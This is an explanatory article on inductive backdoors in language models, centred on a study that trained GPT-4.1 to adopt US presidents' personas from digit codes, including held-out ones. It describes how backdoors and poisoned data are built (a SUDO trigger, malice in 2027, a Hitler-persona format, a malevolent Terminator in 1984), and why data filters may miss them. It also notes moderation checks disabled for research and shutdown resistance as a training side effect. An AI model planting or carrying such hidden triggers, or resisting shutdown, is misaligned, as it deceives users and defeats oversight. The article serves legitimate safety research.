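# Inductive backdoors: how a model trained on number-coded US presidents responds to codes for presidents it never saw

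## Backdoors, and how the presidents experiment was set up

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model answers as usual, so a person who does not know it can use the model for a long time without noticing the backdoor. Traditionally, somebody plants a backdoor by pairing the trigger with the behaviour in the training data. In December 2025, *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, by Betley, Cocola and colleagues, described what it called inductive backdoors, which arise even though neither the trigger nor the behaviour appears in the training data.

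In one of their two demonstrations, the team trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to act like a given US president whenever the prompt contained a string of digits that included that president's number. They left some presidents out of the training data, then tested the model on the strings for those presidents. In some training runs, but not all, the model acted like the right president for every string.

### Fine-tuning and personas

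A language model gets most of its knowledge in pre-training, a long first stage in which it learns general patterns from vast amounts of text. Fine-tuning comes afterwards. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines it as adapting a pre-trained model to a specific task or domain through further training on data for that task. In the fine-tuning discussed here, each example pairs a prompt with the answer the trainer wants, and training gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make those answers more probable. One full pass through the examples is an epoch. Training also involves some randomness, for instance in the order of the examples. The random seed is the number that determines these random choices, so training on the same data with a different seed can produce a somewhat different model.

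Fine-tuning on a small dataset can have surprisingly wide effects. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the presidents experiment, described a chat model as simulating a character, the assistant, which is normally helpful, harmless and honest but which fine-tuning can alter. A persona is such a character, or a looser set of traits that the model adopts when it answers. Betley and colleagues stress the looser sense. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 only on bird names that people used in the 19th century but no longer use. The model then began to act as if it were the 19th century on subjects unrelated to birds, and said there were 38 US states. By a "19th-century persona" they mean any behaviours and characters that fit that period, not necessarily one consistent Victorian. They use the term "weird generalization" for a broad, unexpected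 change like this after training on narrow data.

### Ordinary backdoors

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a backdoor in the traditional way. They took up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary document and added a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, followed by several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Models whose pre-training text included enough of these documents wrote fluently until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. Planting examples in training data to make a model behave as an attacker wants is called data poisoning.

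Betley and colleagues illustrate the same thing with a more sinister example, which they credit to Hubinger and colleagues (2024). In it, the training data show the assistant acting maliciously in 2027 and behaving well in other years. Both the trigger (the year) and the behaviour (the malice) are in the data, so the model only has to memorize the link between them. Someone who read the whole dataset would find malicious answers to prompts set in 2027 and could describe the backdoor before training began.

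### Backdoors that the data do not contain

Betley and colleagues define an inductive backdoor as one where neither the trigger nor the target behaviour appears in the training data, so the model learns both by generalizing from other material.

Another of their experiments falls just short of being an inductive backdoor. They wrote harmless biographical answers that fit Adolf Hitler (such as Wagner for favourite music), gave them a distinctive format, and mixed them into a dataset that was 97% ordinary, well-behaved material. The resulting model behaved like Hitler when a question came in the distinctive format and normally when it did not. The bad behaviour came from generalization, but the trigger format was in the training data.

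### The design of the presidents experiment

The presidents experiment builds an inductive backdoor from a series of ordinary ones. Betley and colleagues use a sequence with a natural order, the presidents of the United States. For each number n, the trigger is a string of digits that is random except for n in a fixed position, and the behaviour is to act like the n-th president. They fine-tune GPT-4.1 on the triggers and behaviours for some presidents and hold out the rest, so neither the trigger nor the persona of a held-out president appears in the training data. They then give the model a held-out president's trigger and test whether it acts like the right president.

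For the presidents in the training data, the backdoors are like the 2027 one, because the data includes both the cue and the behaviour. The inductive backdoors are the codes for the presidents left out of the data.

The string that Betley and colleagues give as an example is 57201609, which triggers Abraham Lincoln, the 16th president. Digit by digit it looks like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
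|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 5 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Role | noise | noise | noise | noise | n | n | noise | noise |

Only the fifth and sixth digits carry information. The strings 57201609 and 83441672 both stand for Lincoln, the 16th president, although their other six digits all differ. Changing only the sixth digit of the first string gives 57201709, which stands for the 17th president, Andrew Johnson. If the six noise digits vary freely, a million different strings stand for Lincoln, and a model that had only memorized some of them whole could not interpret a new one.

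Some of the noise digits also match other presidents' numbers. In Lincoln's string, the third and fourth digits are 20, which is James Garfield's number, and the last two are 09, which is William Henry Harrison's if a leading zero is allowed. A model that searched the string for presidents' numbers would find several, and could not tell from that string alone which one matters. It could learn this only by comparing examples, where the digits in one particular position match the number of the president they are paired with.

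In their post, the researchers say they used GPT-4.1 throughout, but they do not give the size of the dataset or list the held-out presidents, so Lincoln may or may not have been one of them. A reader asked how the team had got strongly misaligned models out of OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which blocks some training data. Evans answered that OpenAI had given them access with the moderation checks disabled, under a programme for researchers. He added that some of the experiments probably do not trigger those checks anyway. The presidents experiment seems a plausible example, though Evans did not name any.

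### What a model has to supply for a president it never saw

Suppose the researchers hold out Zachary Taylor, the 12th president, and test the model on the code 48311270. No training example has 12 as its fifth and sixth digits, and none shows the assistant talking like Taylor. To respond as Taylor, the model has to combine the rule that those two digits give the president's number with the historical knowledge that Taylor was the 12th president.

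The rule is to read the fifth and sixth digits as a number, ignore the other digits, and find the president at that position in the list. The model has to learn this rule from fine-tuning, because the researchers made the code up. To answer as Taylor, it also needs the history: he was the 12th president, a career soldier who came to office from the war with Mexico, and a man like that would talk about certain subjects in a certain way. The history has to come from pre-training, because the fine-tuning data leave Taylor out.

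GPT-4.1 almost certainly knew the order of the presidents before the experiment started, since it is common knowledge. So when a run fails on the held-out presidents, the likelier reason is that the model has not learned the rule. It doesn't need the rule for the presidents in the training data, because it could memorize a lookup table that matches 16 in the right place with Lincoln and 11 with James Polk, treating the numbers as arbitrary labels. That table would have no entry for a held-out number such as 12.

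Getting from the training examples to Zachary Taylor takes out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses the term for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that takes real reasoning, without that reasoning appearing in the context window, the text the model can read as it answers. For example, a model might be asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. If it writes out "1989" before answering, it is reasoning in context. If it immediately replies "Camilo José Cela", it has presumably combined the two facts internally.

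There is also an inductive kind, in which the model learns a pattern from many separate training examples. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on documents that gave only the distances between known cities and a mystery place labelled "City 50337". No single document was enough to identify the city, but together they implied Paris. The fine-tuned model could identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its food, with none of the distances in the prompt. The ability was inconsistent across their tasks and weaker in smaller models.

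A commenter was not much impressed by that work. In a companion task, the model had learned a function, such as subtracting 176, under an arbitrary name. The commenter argued that the model could already represent "subtract 176", state it and calculate with it, and that fine-tuning had only linked the new name to a concept from pre-training. In one reply, the team accepted that the results could be explained this way, but pointed out that the models predicted data like their training data much more reliably than they answered the further questions, so learning to do the first did not automatically enable the second.

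The commenter's picture fits the presidents quite well up to a point. The model knows about Taylor from pre-training but lacks a connection from the code to him. However, the training documents named City 50337, so every update could strengthen the connection between that label and Paris. Taylor's number never appears in its position in the code during training, so no update works directly on his connection. If the model learns Taylor's connection at all, it does so as a by-product of learning the connections for other presidents, and only if it learns those in a form that extends to new numbers.

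Evans acknowledges that researchers often cannot be sure whether a model has reasoned or merely recalled something, and that the best they can do is choose examples it is very unlikely to have memorized. The number codes for presidents are a good choice because they are made up.

### The Terminator experiment

The other inductive backdoor in the work of Betley and colleagues is based on the Terminator films. Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a machine programmed to kill in *The Terminator*, set in 1984, and one programmed to protect in the sequels. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the later character's benevolent goals, and the year 1984 never appeared as a trigger in the data. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the model adopted malevolent goals, the opposite of those it was trained on.

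One commenter on their post at first thought this was a bizarrely specific inference for a model to draw from some generally kind goals. The commenter found the result much easier to understand after reading the paper's fuller description, which showed that the goals were so specific that anyone who knew the films would recognize them.

Jorio Cocola, one of the lead authors, replied that this was a good point and that the predictability was part of why the example worked. He added that in practice nobody will know beforehand which extrapolations a model's background knowledge allows, and that the films do not all support the same one. In *Terminator Genisys*, a later entry in the series, the friendly machine has been protecting the heroine since 1973 and protects her in 1984. The fine-tuning data included its statement that it had protected her since 1973. A model could reasonably have concluded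 that 1984 is another year for protecting her, yet it sometimes answered as the villain. Cocola also noted that if fine-tuning only made certain words and their near-synonyms more likely, training on "protect" should favour "defend", not "kill".

The *Genisys* detail is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the outcome was inevitable, but most of the commenter's point still holds. The link between 1984 and a murderous Terminator comes from a very famous story that GPT-4.1 learned in pre-training. Once the training goals have identified the character, the year is enough to evoke the murderous version.

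Pre-training teaches the model who the presidents were and their order in office, but no story connects the code 57201609 to Lincoln. The model has to work out from the fine-tuning data alone how those eight digits encode the number 16. The two experiments also differ in how the tested behavior relates to the training examples. The Terminator model does the reverse of what its examples showed, while a model that speaks as Taylor when it sees Taylor's code continues the pattern its examples suggest.

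## What the runs showed: success on some seeds and a sudden jump in accuracy

Betley and colleagues repeated the presidents fine-tuning with different random seeds. In some runs, accuracy on the held-out presidents climbed from chance to perfect during the second epoch. In the others, it stayed around chance. Both groups improved smoothly on the training examples, with much the same results.

### A chance level of 0.83

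The figure caption in the post gives random accuracy as 0.83, so a model with no idea what the codes mean would still score about 83%. The rise "from chance to perfect" in the successful runs was therefore 17 percentage points, which is smaller than the phrase alone would probably suggest.

In the post, Betley and colleagues do not explain how the test produces such a high baseline. Guessing on a plain multiple-choice question would give at most 50%, with two options, and less with more. The most likely explanation, inferred from the number, is that the test consists of yes-or-no judgements to which the right answer is usually "no". Suppose the tester enters a code and asks, for each of six presidents, whether the model is acting as that one. A model that always answers "no" is right five times out of six, or 83.3%. But with eleven presidents, a model that picks one at random for "yes" and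 answers "no" to the rest would average 83.5%, so the baseline isn't enough to work out how many presidents the team held out.

On either version, a model that can identify all the held-out presidents from their codes scores just 17 points higher than one that can identify none. This narrow range makes partial learning hard to see. In the six-president version, a model that identified a third of the held-out presidents and otherwise answered "no" would score 89%, only six points above chance.

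### Why training loss cannot tell the groups apart

Training loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the answers in its training data. For the presidents in that data, a model can do this either by learning the rule or by memorizing a lookup table. The two differ only on the held-out numbers, which training loss doesn't cover.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, also found that models that never generalized did about as well on new examples like their fine-tuning data as models that did generalize. They pre-trained 278 small language models on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, changing only the seed, and then fine-tuned each one to work out angles between lines joining cities. The cities in each fine-tuning example were either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world. The median model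 got 89% of new examples of that kind right. On examples that mixed the two groups, the models' best accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%.

### What is surprising about the jump

Betley and colleagues put the runs that reached perfect accuracy in one group and the rest in another. The final gap between the groups is a result of this sorting, so it is not evidence of anything. But the sorting does not explain why the successful runs improved so quickly, or why they did so in the second epoch. It also does not explain why the failed runs stayed near chance, since a run that finished at 95% would also have counted as a failure.

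*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) had reported a similar split. The researchers replaced the top layer of a small Qwen model with random values, using 80 different seeds, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, one cluster of runs scored near 0% on a multiple-choice test because those models had not learned the answer format. Another cluster scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, so scoring each answer as right or wrong had not created them.

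That supports the idea that runs can really divide into successes and failures, but it is weaker evidence about how sudden the change is within one run. Accuracy counts each answer as right or wrong, so a model's preferences can shift gradually and still flip many answers at nearly the same time. In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) trained five language models on sentences where the right ending had a close rival, such as "shame" against "guilt". The models' score for the right word sometimes jumped within a single training step. The jumps persisted when the researchers froze the vectors that represent the words, so a sudden rearrangement of those vectors could not be the cause. They traced the jumps to the last stage of the model, which turns internal scores into probabilities. For the presidents, the post reports only accuracy on the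 held-out codes, not a continuous measure, so the change inside the model may have been more gradual than the curve suggests.

### How far it resembles grokking

Betley and colleagues say that the jump resembles grokking, and that they know of no other such transition in out-of-context generalization by a frontier language model. The term comes from *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), which describes a very small network trained on division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The network saw half of all possible equations, with each number as an arbitrary symbol, and had to fill in the other half. It soon answered the training equations almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen equations rose to nearly 100%.

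| | Division modulo 97 (Power and colleagues) | Presidents (Betley and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | About 400,000 parameters | Undisclosed, but vastly larger |
| Fit to the training data | Almost perfect in under 1,000 steps, or about 100 epochs | Improves smoothly; no values in the post |
| Near-perfect accuracy on unseen cases | After about 1,000,000 steps, or 100,000 epochs | During the second epoch |
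| Chance level | About 1% | 83% |

(The epochs in the middle column are a rough conversion from steps, assuming the batch size of 512 that Power and colleagues used in most of their experiments.)

The biggest difference is the delay. The small network needed about a thousand times as many steps to generalize as to fit its training data. The presidents model had seen each example only once when its second epoch began, so there had been no time for a long plateau. It isn't clear from the post that the model had fitted the training examples before the jump.

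A short delay does not rule out grokking, though. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small networks on modular arithmetic under 384 combinations of settings and found delays from 100 steps to over 100,000. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, attribute the delay to networks memorizing faster than they generalize. Their smaller networks generalized before they could memorize and showed no delay, but a delay appeared in larger networks, which memorized faster. GPT-4.1 is large and has already learned about the presidents, so it may both memorize and generalize quickly, but nobody has tested that explanation on this experiment.

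Model size and the small number of epochs are weaker objections. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model pre-trained for roughly one epoch. Its scores on benchmark questions improved well after its loss on related training text had levelled off. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each saved version of the model before testing it, so pre-training alone may not account for the improvement. They tested grammar in their own, much smaller models without fine-tuning. For five kinds of grammatical rule, these models reached 80% accuracy on examples whose key phrase had occurred in the training text before they reached it on examples whose key phrase had not.

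The smooth training loss fits the comparison with grokking quite well, because in grokking too, performance on unseen cases improves without a matching improvement on the training examples. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* that the loss can keep falling after a network gets every training example right, because the network can still make the right answers more probable. Its weights therefore keep changing and may eventually reach values that also work for unseen cases.

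Jeffares and van der Schaar's 2025 position paper, *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, lists three features that make researchers consider an effect more "grokking-like": a long gap between good training and good test performance, a near-perfect fit to the training data, and an abrupt jump. Only the abrupt jump is clear from the post's account of the presidents experiment, so the evidence supports little more than saying that the result resembles grokking.

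Even a closer match between the curves would not show that the same thing was happening inside the models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of trained networks, reports that in modular arithmetic, the part of the network that computes the general solution grows gradually during the plateau, before accuracy changes. But in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), some networks showed the typical delayed jump on two-step questions without getting their answers by correctly working out the intermediate step. The post describes no analysis of the models' internals for the presidents runs.

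### Why the number of seeds matters

The experiment's result depends partly on luck, so it is natural to report how many runs succeed out of the total. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) shows how little a single run can reveal. Ootani trained a tiny language model, with 11,856 parameters, on modular arithmetic using 300 seeds, then repeated every run with a different number of processor threads. This changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. The outcome reversed for 49 of the 300 seeds, but the reversals went in both directions, so the total number of successes rose only from 74 to 81.

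Tests with more seeds did not support any of the three simple conclusions that Ootani's early runs had suggested, one of which was that training on a graphics processor suppresses grokking. Even with ten seeds, the success rate is uncertain by roughly 15 to 30 percentage points either way. For example, if three out of ten presidents runs had succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

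The success rate also depends on the training settings. Ootani varied weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small during training. Without it, 20% of runs generalized, compared with 90% at a moderate amount and none at a large amount. If the presidents experiment is similar, a different learning rate or a few more examples could greatly change the share of successful runs.

Yang and Park's results give some reason to expect that. They fine-tuned seven of their pre-trained models with fourteen seeds each. The models that generalized well or poorly did so consistently, and only the borderline models' results depended much on the fine-tuning seed. The presidents runs all started from GPT-4.1, but only some succeeded. By analogy, GPT-4.1 would be a borderline model for this task under these settings, although it is very large and Yang and Park's models were very small.

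It is also unclear whether the failed runs would have succeeded with more training. Kataria found that near the boundary between success and failure, chance can decide whether a network generalizes before training ends, which suggests that some failed runs only needed more time. Others might fail however long they train. Tian and colleagues changed how they split the addition problems, so that pairs such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 were either both used for training or both used for testing. With the same model and nearly the same number of examples, accuracy on the unseen problems stayed low for all ten seeds. The choice of held-out presidents could matter in a similar way.

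Repeating the runs would also be useful because sudden transitions in closely related experiments have proved hard to reproduce. Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in a narrow area can make it misbehave broadly, and earlier work had reported an abrupt shift inside the model when this happens. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the misbehaviour in a 14-billion-parameter model, but the internal shift did not consistently accompany it.

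The post on the presidents experiment doesn't give the number of runs or the share that succeeded, so "some seeds" could mean most or only a few. It also doesn't state how long training lasted, so a reader cannot tell how long the failed runs continued after the second epoch.

Betley and colleagues repeated "selected experiments" on a range of open models, and they conclude that their generalizations are not a quirk of GPT-4.1. They do not say in the post whether they repeated the presidents experiment, so the post's evidence for this result comes only from GPT-4.1.

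## Why a model might learn the rule instead of memorizing the codes

In the presidents experiment, a model can fit the training data equally well by memorizing which number goes with which president or by learning the general rule, but only the rule covers the held-out presidents.

Betley and colleagues explain why fine-tuning might favour the broader of two options that fit the training data equally well. They wrote the explanation for their bird names experiment and call it post hoc, which they distinguish from predicting how a model will generalize. They think similar arguments apply to some of their other experiments, but their post doesn't work through the presidents experiment, so applying the explanation there extends their argument.

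### The argument from the bird names

GPT-4.1 took on a 19th-century persona after three epochs of training on only 208 examples, in which every prompt was a request for a bird species.

A modern assistant would almost never answer only with archaic bird names, so the training data are very improbable if the assistant is modern. They are much more probable if it always has a 19th-century persona, but they are just as probable if it has that persona only when asked about birds. The bird-only persona also looks easy to learn, since the prompts were all alike, so it is unclear why the model's behaviour changed so broadly.

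The researchers answer with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after seeing some data:

posterior ∝ likelihood × prior

The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the data, the posterior is its probability afterwards, and the likelihood is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The two 19th-century hypotheses have the same likelihood, so the one with the higher prior also has the higher posterior. Betley and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning in effect penalizes complexity, and that this penalty acts as a prior against the bird-only version.

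Betley and colleagues have some indirect evidence for the penalty. Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on malicious medical advice and compared models that misbehaved broadly with models that misbehaved only on medical questions. To perform equally well on the training data, the narrow models needed larger weights overall, as measured by the parameter norm. Betley and colleagues say the same test could be applied to their own experiments.

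A smaller norm would itself need explaining, and the researchers speculate that the explanation lies in pre-training. GPT-4.1's pre-training data includes many texts by 19th-century speakers and presumably none by someone who sounds Victorian only when discussing birds, so the model should already have a good representation of 19th-century speakers. The fine-tuning also used few examples and a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, so the model probably had to work mostly with representations it already had.

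*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers a formal parallel by analysing out-of-context reasoning in a one-layer model. The paper traces this ability to a bias towards small-norm solutions in gradient descent, the standard training procedure. The same bias leads the model to connect facts that merely occur together, so a preference for simple solutions doesn't guarantee correct ones.

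### Applying it to the presidents

For the presidents, the rule corresponds to the general 19th-century persona, and the table corresponds to the bird-only persona. The numbers below are invented, on the assumption that only these two hypotheses fit the data at all well.

| Hypothesis | Likelihood | Prior | Likelihood × prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.027 | 75% |
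| Table | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 25% |

The rule is three times as probable as the table both before and after the update, because their likelihoods are equal and cancel out. Changing 0.9 to 0.5 in both rows would therefore leave the posteriors the same, while swapping the priors would swap the posteriors.

One reason the rule would have the higher prior is that a table could pair the numbers with the presidents in any order. Five numbers and five presidents can be matched in 120 ways, only one of which is chronological. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that tables as a group are ten times as probable as the rule, and that this probability is spread evenly over the 120 tables. The correct table then has only a twelfth of the rule's prior. With three presidents there are just six possible tables, and the correct one would be more probable than the rule, by five to three. On this reasoning,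 adding more presidents to the training data should help a model find the rule, but adding more codes for the same presidents should not.

The even spread is unrealistic, though. GPT-4.1 saw phrases like "the 16th president, Abraham Lincoln" many times in training, so the chronological table is surely easier for it to learn than a scrambled one. The penalty on the correct table is therefore smaller than counting alone would give.

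A commenter on the post by Betley and colleagues offered a more mechanical explanation, which may fit the presidents better. In the commenter's view, fine-tuning strengthens whatever circuits already help the model produce the right answers, and a pre-trained model already has one for acting like a 19th-century person. This could happen instead of learning a special case from scratch, or alongside it, in which case the broad change may just be easier to notice. For the presidents, the existing circuit would be whatever lets GPT-4.1 answer "Who was the 12th president?". If fine-tuning connects the code's digits to that circuit, the model can recognize Taylor's code as well as the others.

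This is compatible with the Bayesian account, since a large part of the model's prior is what it already contains. It also suggests a control experiment, which is to fine-tune again with the presidents assigned to the numbers in random order, so that there is no rule to learn. If the model fitted the scrambled codes as quickly as the chronological ones, its knowledge of the order would probably not be helping it fit the training data. The post doesn't mention such a control. For the bird names, another commenter proposed mixing modern-style answers to other prompts into the data and checking whether the model then needed more bird examples to learn the old names equally well.

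### What the account leaves unexplained

The account gives a reason why a model might learn the rule, but it doesn't by itself explain why only some seeds did. An exact Bayesian calculation depends on the data and the prior, and all the runs used the same data and started from the same model, so the posterior would be the same for each run. To predict from a posterior of 75% that three runs in four will find the rule, one has to assume that fine-tuning picks solutions in proportion to their posterior probability, and the post doesn't argue for that assumption.

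Equal likelihoods also make the sudden jump in accuracy hard to explain, because the odds between rule and table would never change, however much data the model sees. For the odds to change during training, the rule has to fit slightly better than the table, at least for a while. Suppose the rule starts at odds of 1 to 20 and makes each training answer 1% more probable than the table does. The rule's probability would rise from 5% to 27% after 200 examples, 73% after 400 and 95% after 600. Steady evidence can therefore produce an S-shaped curve, and a 1% difference would be hard to see in the training loss.

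The Bayesian argument doesn't explain why the jump came in the second epoch. By then the model was seeing the same examples again, and a strict Bayesian learns nothing from repeated data. Gradient descent does keep changing the weights when examples repeat, so the Bayesian calculation is only a loose analogy for it. Explaining the timing would require an account of how the weights change during training.

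### Personas from facts in a prompt

Using the rule also requires the model to take on the right persona. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested how easily that happens without fine-tuning. They put short biographical questions and answers in the prompt, each harmless and none naming the person, and then asked the model about other things. Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler half the time after about six facts about him, and the rate rose along an S-shaped curve with the number of facts.

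They also tried Lincoln, Franklin Roosevelt and Washington. By 32 examples, 40–60% of responses were related to the president. They found essentially no shift, even with 90 examples, when they used the bird names, German city names and Israeli dishes that Betley and colleagues had used for fine-tuning.

Berczi and colleagues also interpret this in Bayesian terms. A well-known person is a broad concept that the model learned in pre-training and that explains many separate facts, while a list of dishes or birds is less likely to suggest a coherent persona. They argue that prompting and fine-tuning act on the same underlying belief about which persona to adopt. The bird names don't fit that account well, because fine-tuning on them did bring out a 19th-century persona. The amount of evidence may be part of the reason, since fine-tuning involved 624 presentations (208 examples over three epochs),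 compared with at most 90 in the prompt. The difference could also mean that prompting and fine-tuning are less alike than the researchers think.

For the presidents experiment, these results support only the claim that a model can arrive at a president's persona from partial evidence. The prompts contained biographical facts but no number codes, so there was no rule to find and no held-out president to test it on. The closest thing to a code was in a version of the Hitler experiment that put tags around the biographical facts and mixed them with untagged, ordinary assistant answers. The persona then appeared mainly when the question was tagged too. Because the same tags appeared in the examples, this was an ordinary backdoor built inside a prompt.

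A reader who tried to replicate the work found that Llama, given 15 facts in the prompt, sometimes replied that the user appeared to be assembling a profile of somebody. The reader objected that this looked more like following an implicit instruction to play a part than a change of persona. The researchers had seen the same thing and agreed that persona induction by prompting is "largely role-play". They maintained that it is still a way of taking on a persona, and said that fine-tuned personas had seemed less like an act in early experiments.

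*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) casts some doubt on that last point. The researchers gave models 15 historical personas by several methods, including the fact prompts of Berczi and colleagues and fine-tuning on 300 answers in character. They then took claims that each persona would have believed but that are now known to be false, and used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to check whether the model had come to represent those claims as true. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones 1, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on a persona moved the claims by only 0.05. Fine-tuning a model to be broadly misaligned moved false claims about historical evils by 0.28. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may be measuring something other than belief, but the results suggest that fine-tuning on a character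 can leave a model's view of the facts mostly unchanged.

Role-play is less of a problem for the presidents experiment, which tests whether the model acts like the right president. Even if the model is only playing Taylor, it still has to work out from the code that Taylor is the president to play.

Fine-tuning can also give a model a broad persona from a much weaker cue than a biography. In an experiment posted in January 2026, a researcher had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-4o-mini rated almost all of the rewrites politically neutral, but GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on them still gave significantly more authoritarian answers on a political questionnaire. The effect was smaller but still present when half the excerpts were left in Wallace's own words. Learning the style was apparently enough for the model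 to pick up some of Trump's politics. Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini may have passed on its own traits through the text, as models sometimes do, though it isn't obvious why those traits would be authoritarian.

### Can anyone predict the generalization in advance?

Betley and colleagues offer no general theory for predicting how a model will generalize from a given dataset, and they suspect one may be hard to find. Several groups tried to make such predictions in the second half of 2026, with mixed success.

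People are not good at predicting what behaviour a dataset will cause in a model trained on it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed machine-learning researchers 64 datasets and asked which of eight behaviours each would cause. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86%, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", a side effect of two thirds of the datasets. When only the behaviour that the dataset was meant to cause counted as correct, the model scored 57% and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

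In a harder test, frontier models did little better than chance. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would noticeably increase a given fault, such as sycophancy. The main score was the probability of ranking a case where the fault increased above one where it didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Models that only read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A purpose-built forecaster reached 0.80 by combining an AI auditor's reading of the dataset with how often each fault had appeared in earlier runs and how prone the model already was to it. Chen and colleagues measured the faults with multiple-choice questions and used only datasets of about 1,000 examples, so it is unclear whether the results extend to other measures or dataset sizes.

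Earlier training runs seem to be the best guide to how new training will generalize. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models towards each of 24 traits and measured the effects on the other 23. These side effects in one model correlated at 0.71 with those of the same training on the other models. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 correlated with the actual side effects at only about 0.35, and the models' predictions about themselves at 0.24. Hunter and colleagues conclude that persona selection, the idea that training chooses among characters learned in pre-training, is partly right but far from a complete explanation. One reason is that different training methods had different side effects for the same trait.

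In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models to give, for example, unsafe medical advice, then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on other subjects. After a standard statistical transformation, plotting the rate on the trained subject against the rate on other subjects gave roughly a straight line, which was similar across models and most training settings. For a model left out when fitting the line, it typically explained 67% of the variation in unsafe advice on other subjects, and 94% for sycophancy. This method can't predict a new model's behavior from the training data alone, because it requires fine-tuning some models to fit the line and then fine-tuning the new one.

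Two other groups measured models' internal states before fine-tuning, and they disagree about personas. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned models under different system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The further a prompt moved the model's internal state from its default persona, the more the new behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in two models. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close each test question was to the training data in the untrained model's internal representation. Closer questions drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models that were only prompted to be evil showed no consistent pattern, which the researchers take as evidence against the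 persona explanation. That seems too strong, because a fine-tuned persona needn't behave like a prompted one, and Sturgeon and colleagues found that the two can differ a great deal internally.

None of these methods is well suited to the presidents experiment. A held-out code looks almost exactly like the training codes, so a measure of distance might predict that the model will act like some president, but probably not which one. Mukherjee and colleagues' straight line would fail too, because the successful and unsuccessful runs did about equally well on the training examples and differed only on the held-out ones. Because the outcome changed with the seed, even a perfect analysis of the dataset could give only the probability that a run would find the rule. Ye and colleagues ran into the same limit when some of their datasets no longer produced the side effect after they trained on them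 again.

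## What the result implies for data poisoning

Betley and colleagues suggest that attackers could use inductive backdoors to poison data stealthily, and that filtering out suspicious data may not be enough to prevent this kind of generalization.

### Why a filter might miss an inductive backdoor

A data filter, whether a keyword search, a trained classifier or a person reading the file, can only judge the examples in the dataset. If it looks for a trigger together with its behaviour, it will not find an inductive backdoor, however thorough it is, because the dataset contains neither. For example, if Zachary Taylor is held out, there are no Taylor examples to delete.

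A filter might still catch the backdoor, even though Taylor's code is not in the training data. The model can respond to that code only if it has learned the rule from other presidents' codes, which are in the data. Deleting those examples would remove Taylor's backdoor too, even if nobody had thought of Taylor. The examples are also fairly conspicuous, because they pair strings of digits in the prompts with answers in the voices of various presidents. A reviewer who compared a few examples for the same president would see which digits stay the same, and could then write Taylor's code without having seen it.

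The datasets that Betley and colleagues discuss differ in how much they leave out:

| Backdoor | Trigger in the data? | Behaviour in the data? | What a reviewer could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malice in 2027 | Yes | Yes | Malicious answers |
| Hitler persona | Yes, as a format | No | Oddly formatted answers that together fit one man |
| Held-out president | No | No | Codes paired with other presidents |
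| Terminator in 1984 | No | No | Goals that match a film character |

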